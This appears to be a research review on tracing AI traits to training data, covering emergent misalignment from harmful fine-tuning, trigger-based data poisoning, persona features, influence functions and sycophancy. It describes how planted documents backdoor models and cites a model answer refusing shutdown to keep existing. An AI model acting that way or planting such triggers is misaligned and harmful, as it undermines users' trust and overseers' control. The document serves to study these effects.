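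*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports the effect in much smaller models. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers from the same fields.

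| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Parameter updates | 43 | About 338 |
| Test | 240 unfinished sentences | The original eight questions |
| Open models affected | 2 of 12 in both runs | 4 of 4, with one run each |

The number of examples was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The number of updates might explain it, because Vetter and colleagues used smaller batches and updated the parameters about eight times as often. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late. By the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment, the affected open models had trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples and had learned 93% of the coding skill on average. But the difference could also come from the training subjects, which were not the same in the two studies, or from the eight questions, which tend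 to give high rates of misalignment.

The choice of examples matters too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected subset containing 5% of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different subset of the same size led to only 20%. Removing a fifth of the harmful examples could lower the rate by 5 points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were removed.

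In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how far misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned models on 4,100 harmful examples from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as tutoring about medicine or summarising text about sport. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but less easily to other tasks. A model that learned to give bad medical tutoring was likely to give bad financial tutoring, but less likely to write a harmful summary. The documents that produce a disposition might therefore need to be counted separately for each task.

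### A nearly constant number of planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that the number of poisoned documents can matter far more than their share of the training data. They planted documents that make a model behave abnormally when a particular trigger appears in its prompt. A small, nearly constant number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

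*Hubble* found dilution instead. Its models memorised an ordinary passage less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Model size explains at most part of the contrast. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution in the poisoning experiments. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text fourfold for each of their two smallest models, close to the fivefold difference in *Hubble*, and the results hardly changed.

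One possible explanation is that when a trigger appears only in the planted documents, adding clean text doesn't change what an ideal predictor expects after it. By contrast, a passage from a novel consists of ordinary words and phrases that also occur elsewhere, followed by different text. A real network relies partly on these shorter contexts to predict what comes next, so a larger corpus gives it more evidence for other continuations.

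But isolation can't be the whole explanation, because a larger corpus also weakened the *Hubble* models' memory of a password, which has no competing continuations either. The planted documents in the poisoning study all taught one simple rule, so each could reinforce the others, while a password is an arbitrary string that the model has to store exactly. Souly and colleagues also judged success against a threshold that the successful attacks passed easily, which could hide slight dilution.

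It is still a hypothesis that learning an isolated trigger depends on the number of documents containing it, while learning from ordinary text depends on that text's share of the corpus. Researchers could test this by planting the same number of harmless documents in corpora of several sizes. The documents would vary in their cue (an invented word or a common phrase) and in what they teach (a single rule or many unrelated strings).

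Isolation doesn't prevent forgetting. In one of the poisoning experiments, the planted behaviour slowly faded when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of updates on planted text to learn the behaviour, but they leave this for later work. If so, the number of updates could also matter for emergent misalignment.

#### Cues in fine-tuning data

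Some fine-tuning results fit the hypothesis. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model trained on harmful medical examples with a trigger gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present. With the trigger, its rate of misaligned answers was 22.8% at the lowest proportion of benign data and still 18.5% at the highest. Benign examples without the trigger seem to have done little to counteract the harmful ones.

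*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar effect with a more natural cue. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. All the harmful recipes, and only those, were for fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the prompt mentioned something related to fish, such as a fishing trip. They did so more often when more of the recipes were harmful. Because the total stayed at 6,000, the number and share of harmful recipes rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

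Most dispositions have no such cue. People make mistakes and ask for praise in every kind of document, and the replies vary. If the hypothesis is right, how sycophantic a model becomes should depend on the proportion of those replies that are sycophantic, except where a distinctive feature separates some replies from the rest.

### Selecting a trait and creating one

Someone who thinks dispositions come from diffuse exposure can reply that these small datasets select a persona the model had already learned from a very large number of pretraining documents, as in the persona selection model, rather than create a disposition. The number of examples needed to select a trait would then be weak evidence of the number needed to create it.

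The bird experiment makes this plausible. A list of old bird names contains nothing about telegraphs, so the model must have learned from other documents what a nineteenth-century writer would consider recent, and the bird names only had to indicate which kind of writer to imitate.

Studies of models' internal features also support the reply. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature that controls the effect, and found that a few hundred benign examples could restore alignment. Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in their four models. Strengthening one such feature in a Gemma model trained on good advice produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

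*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning needs such features. The researchers found a set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before fine-tuning it, then removed those directions from its hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it had nothing to generalise. The directions came from a model already trained as an assistant, so they may have formed during post-training rather than pretraining.

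Two other studies suggest that a model's earlier training affects what fine-tuning does to it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned bad habits while playing a character, such as a playful mentor. The habits spread more widely in all nine conditions when the researchers first trained the character to respond like the model's default persona.

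#### Other explanations

Selection may not be the only process. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how models answered questionnaires while playing different characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the models portrayed the characters more crudely, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged their ability to keep personas distinct. The models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, so Schreiber and Goldstein propose that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment. They caution that those models may instead be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

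The late appearance of misalignment also counts against the strictest version of selection, in which ten examples could be enough. The open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study needed more than 1,000 examples to become misaligned. The shift may still begin immediately. In the Qwen experiment, the first update on insecure code pushed the model towards broad misalignment more than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material did. A small change like this could build up for a long time before it affected the model's answers.

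#### Villains in stories and a villainous assistant

Vetter and colleagues also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features, to find the kind of text those features correspond to. The top results included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did cause it after a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses.

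OpenAI similarly found that fine-tuning on bad answers written by people produced little misalignment. Once the researchers excluded models that had become incoherent, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every human-written dataset.

This fits the idea that creating a persona and selecting one require different documents. A story about a tyrant can teach a model how tyrants talk without providing evidence that the Assistant is one. But the results don't show that such stories created the features. The web documents were a stand-in for pretraining data that the developers have not released, and nobody retrained a model without them. The converted text also differed from the stories in format and phrasing, and either could explain the difference in results.

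### Fine-tuning a model that never learned the trait

A direct test would fine-tune a model whose pretraining lacked the trait on the same examples. If the examples only select an existing persona, they should have a much narrower effect on this model. If the model became broadly misaligned just as readily, the examples must have created the disposition, and the reply would be wrong. Two studies have done part of this experiment.

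In a test by Tice and colleagues, training on harmful advice made all four of their main models broadly misaligned, including the one whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove text about AIs. No version of pretraining was consistently better, so a model doesn't seem to need much text about bad AIs to develop emergent misalignment. But the filter kept most text about cruel or domineering people. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model said that men should hold most decision-making power, an opinion it could have learned from human authors.

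Askin and colleagues controlled all of the training data for small models by using artificial sequences instead of language. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence, and the researchers called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained four models on data with different shares of misaligned answers, trained all four to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers for one task in one subject. This last stage used only 128 examples, in eight updates.

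| Share of misaligned answers in pretraining | Misaligned answers elsewhere, easy task | Misaligned answers elsewhere, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15% to 18% | About 7% |
| 100% | 15% to 18% | About 15% |

"Elsewhere" means every combination of subject and task except the one used for fine-tuning. For the hard task, more exposure in pretraining made the later change spread further, even in relative terms. The rate elsewhere rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the fine-tuned combination. Pretraining exposure can therefore affect how broadly a few examples change a model. But the share in pretraining never went below 32.5%, so every model had already learned the misaligned answers. The labels are also arbitrary, since neither answer is harmful. Askin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern holds for natural language.

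A full test should measure both whether each model becomes misaligned and how many fine-tuning examples that takes. Suppose pretraining gives the harmful persona a starting probability of one in 100, and filtering cuts this to one in a million. If every fine-tuning example doubles the odds, the filtered model needs about 14 more examples to make up the difference, too few to notice in a set of 5,400. If it takes 150 examples to double the odds, the filtered model needs about 2,000 more. Comparing the models only after fine-tuning ends could miss either delay.

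An invented trait would be easier to control than cruelty, which is probably impossible to remove completely from a web corpus, and a model trained on what was left might be worse in other ways. Researchers could write documents about a fictional guild whose members always greet people in rhyme, refuse to haggle and give away their tools. They would pretrain several models on different numbers of these documents, including none, then fine-tune each only on rhymed greetings. If the model trained without guild documents also started refusing to haggle, the greetings would have created the link between the habits. If only models trained with guild documents did so, the smallest number of those documents that worked would be an estimate of how many it takes to create the persona, and the number of greetings would be an estimate of how many it takes to select it.

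## Searching for the documents behind a fact or a trait

Experiments with invented traits start from known documents. More often, researchers start with a finished model that has some trait, such as flattering its users, and want to know which training documents are responsible. Training-data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to a given output. Researchers can look for matching words, calculate the effect of a small change to the training data, compare the model's internal states, or retrain the model without the suspected documents.

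### Matching the words

The simplest method is text search. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its full training data, from pretraining to post-training. The tool takes 4.5 seconds on average to trace an answer of about 450 tokens. For a fact, it can find pages that state the fact in the same words, but it misses paraphrases. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that page. For a style, the tool finds stock phrases, which may occur in thousands of unrelated documents.

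*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Few of the model's words matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably very short, so it could not account for much of the total. Still, tracing the model's phrasing to training documents doesn't explain why it chose one side over the other.

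### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate how a model would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

- θ is the list of the model's parameters after training.
- *z* is a training document, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on it.
- ∇*L*, the gradient, lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases.
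- *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of "Florence" after a question about Dante, and ∇*f* is its gradient.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull of one document into a change in the parameters.
- ᵀ means that the last step is to multiply two lists item by item and add up the results.

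Suppose a model has one parameter, with ∇*L* = −2, *H* = 4 and ∇*f* = 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Adding another copy of the document to a corpus of *N* documents would raise *f* by about 1.5/*N*.

A large model's Hessian is too big to compute exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They explain that the formula approximates how the finished model would change if someone gave the document a little more weight, with a penalty for moving far from the model's current parameters and predictions. It doesn't estimate the result of retraining from scratch, so the method could miss documents that mattered early in training, such as those that helped the models in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments learn how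 to look up facts.

Grosse and colleagues searched for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the answer, such as one about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared the answer's theme. They included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that its crew can't stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play mostly imitates similar behaviour in the training text.

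No single passage explained an answer. In the eight cases plotted, no passage had an influence above 1. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer, but 1% of 5 million passages is still 50,000.

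The method can also miss sources of facts. Passages had almost no influence unless the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. A search for the source of "Dante was born in Florence" might therefore miss a page that says "Florence, the birthplace of Dante".

### Facts and mathematical procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made the closest measured comparison of concentrated and shared sources in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining passages by their influence on the answers of two models from Cohere. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required two-step arithmetic, calculating a slope or solving a linear equation. The researchers checked how often the answer appeared in the 500 most influential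 passages, the top 0.01%.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that the larger model's figure for facts is lower because its questions were more obscure. The gap between facts and reasoning partly reflects which answers the passages contained. In a random subset of the passages, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one.

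How influence carried over between questions is more relevant to dispositions. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The models therefore seem to have drawn on passages about the procedure. If sycophancy works the same way, the same documents should influence it across subjects, though perhaps not across tasks, because influence didn't generally carry over from one kind of mathematics to another.

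There may be only a few shared sources. For the larger model, explanations of how to calculate a slope appeared 51 times in the top-100 lists for the 20 slope questions, but those appearances came from only eight different passages. The top passages also held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, although Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. But individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The study therefore gives good evidence that models combine what they learn about a procedure, and weaker evidence that the influence is spread across many passages.

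The 5 million passages were also only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare mathematical passages outside the sample, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple problems. A complete search is possible for a smaller corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a gradient-based method that scored all 365 million passages in C4 to trace facts in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

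### Starting from a trait instead of an answer

An influence search usually starts from one answer, which is a problem for traits because most of the words in a flattering answer, for example, have nothing to do with flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned partly on harmful opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead measured influence on the strength of a persona vector for "evil" in the model's hidden states, the top results were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

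To check the rankings, they removed the highest-scoring examples from four fine-tuning datasets and retrained the model. The trait weakened every time, and the searches based on the persona vector worked better than ordinary influence functions.

Other methods save computation by leaving out parts of the formula. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. When Grosse and colleagues used it to search pretraining data, it returned passages with no noticeable connection to the query. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that a version of it worked almost as well as the full method on fine-tuning data.

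Activation similarity also drops the gradients, and instead measures how far a document's hidden states point along the persona vector. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples this way in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for the full calculation. The method worked well when the training text resembled the test, but it sometimes failed to identify harmful examples among flawed mathematics solutions, which don't look evil. Yang and colleagues used much the same shortcut to produce their published sycophancy scores for datasets.

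Searching for a style by activation similarity can return documents on almost any topic. Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents drawn equally from 24 topics. The top documents for features related to villains came mostly from a few topics, but for some features related to sarcasm and other rhetorical habits, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top 1,000.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested activation similarity on an unintended behaviour. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters sometimes complied with a harmful request if a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, followed it. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the model's 378,341 preference examples by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this change in behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, 8% of the data, and retraining cut harmful responses by about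 63% but did not eliminate them. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those examples instead cut harmful responses by 78%.

### Deleting the top 1,000 documents

A simplified calculation shows why deleting the same number of documents can remove a fact but leave a trait intact. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 30 that support a fact and 5 million that support a trait. Assume also that each supporting document contributes equally, that the contributions add up, and that a perfect search ranks the supporting documents first. A developer deletes the top 1,000 documents for each and retrains the model.

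| | Fact | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents | 30 | 5,000,000 |
| Support lost by deleting the top 1,000 | 100% | 0.02% |
| Supporting documents expected in a random sample of 5 million | 0.15 | 25,000 |

By contrast, the last row shows that a search through the random sample has only about a 14% chance of finding any document that supports the fact. It would find thousands that support the trait, but deleting 1,000 of them would make almost no difference.

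Real documents don't contribute equally. If the top 1% of the trait's documents provided between 12% and 52% of its support, as in the influence scores from Grosse and colleagues, the top 1,000 would provide at least 0.24% at the low end of that range and at least 1.04% at the high end. Their share could be much higher if influence is also very uneven within that 1%.

The contributions of individual documents also don't simply add up. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports a misalignment rate of about 45% after fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, though simple addition would predict about a twentieth of the effect. Many of the examples must therefore have been redundant. Documents about the same fact are also partly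 redundant. By the rough formula for BLOOM, halving the number of documents about a fact lowers accuracy by about three percentage points rather than halving it.

The calculation also leaves out documents that work against the trait, such as candid replies. The documents that show a trait most plainly may not contribute most to it. In the career-advice experiment, removing the fifth of the documents that a safety classifier rated most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, but removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it.

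### When the search fails

If a developer deletes the 1,000 top-ranked documents and the model flatters as much as before, the trait doesn't depend on those documents as long as the rest of the corpus is present. The deleted documents may still have contributed to the trait, because other documents can make up for their absence. The result also doesn't show that the trait is diffuse, since a well-covered fact would survive the same deletion.

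The search may also have ranked the wrong documents highest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

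Sometimes a trait comes from a reward signal rather than a document. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins, but earlier models with the same habit had probably written some of them. A text search of that data would find the examples but not the reward signal.

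Researchers could make a failed search more informative by first planting 1,000 documents that show an invented habit in the training data. If the search finds them and deleting them removes the habit, the method can detect a concentrated source. If the same method then found no such source for flattery, that would be better evidence that none exists.

### Testing whole groups of documents

Looking for the source, register, dataset or training stage responsible for a trait is often more useful than looking for individual documents. Comparing checkpoints can narrow down the stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two kinds of sycophancy. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in its prompt. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objected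 was largely absent from the base models but present in every model after post-training. A search for the source of "sycophancy" could therefore mix up two habits that need separate searches.

The second finding seems to conflict with the SycEval results from Yang and colleagues, though the prompts in that test may have encouraged base models to change their answers.

A checkpoint comparison can't show which part of a stage caused the change. To find out, researchers need to train one model with a whole group of documents and another without it, as Tice and colleagues did when they filtered out text about AI. The second model should get the same amount of other text instead, and both should get the same post-training. Several runs of each version would show whether the difference between them is larger than the variation between runs. Preference data could also be grouped by which model wrote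 the responses. OLMo 2's dataset had responses from 20 models.

Removing one group at a time can still give the wrong answer. Suppose forum threads and novels can each teach a model to flatter, and that it flatters in 30% of its replies after training on either or both, but in only 10% after training on neither. Removing either group alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. To find the joint effect, the researcher has to train four models: one with both groups, one with only the forums, one with only the novels, and one with neither. Each extra group doubles the number of models, so five groups would take 32 pretraining runs, which is realistic only for small models.
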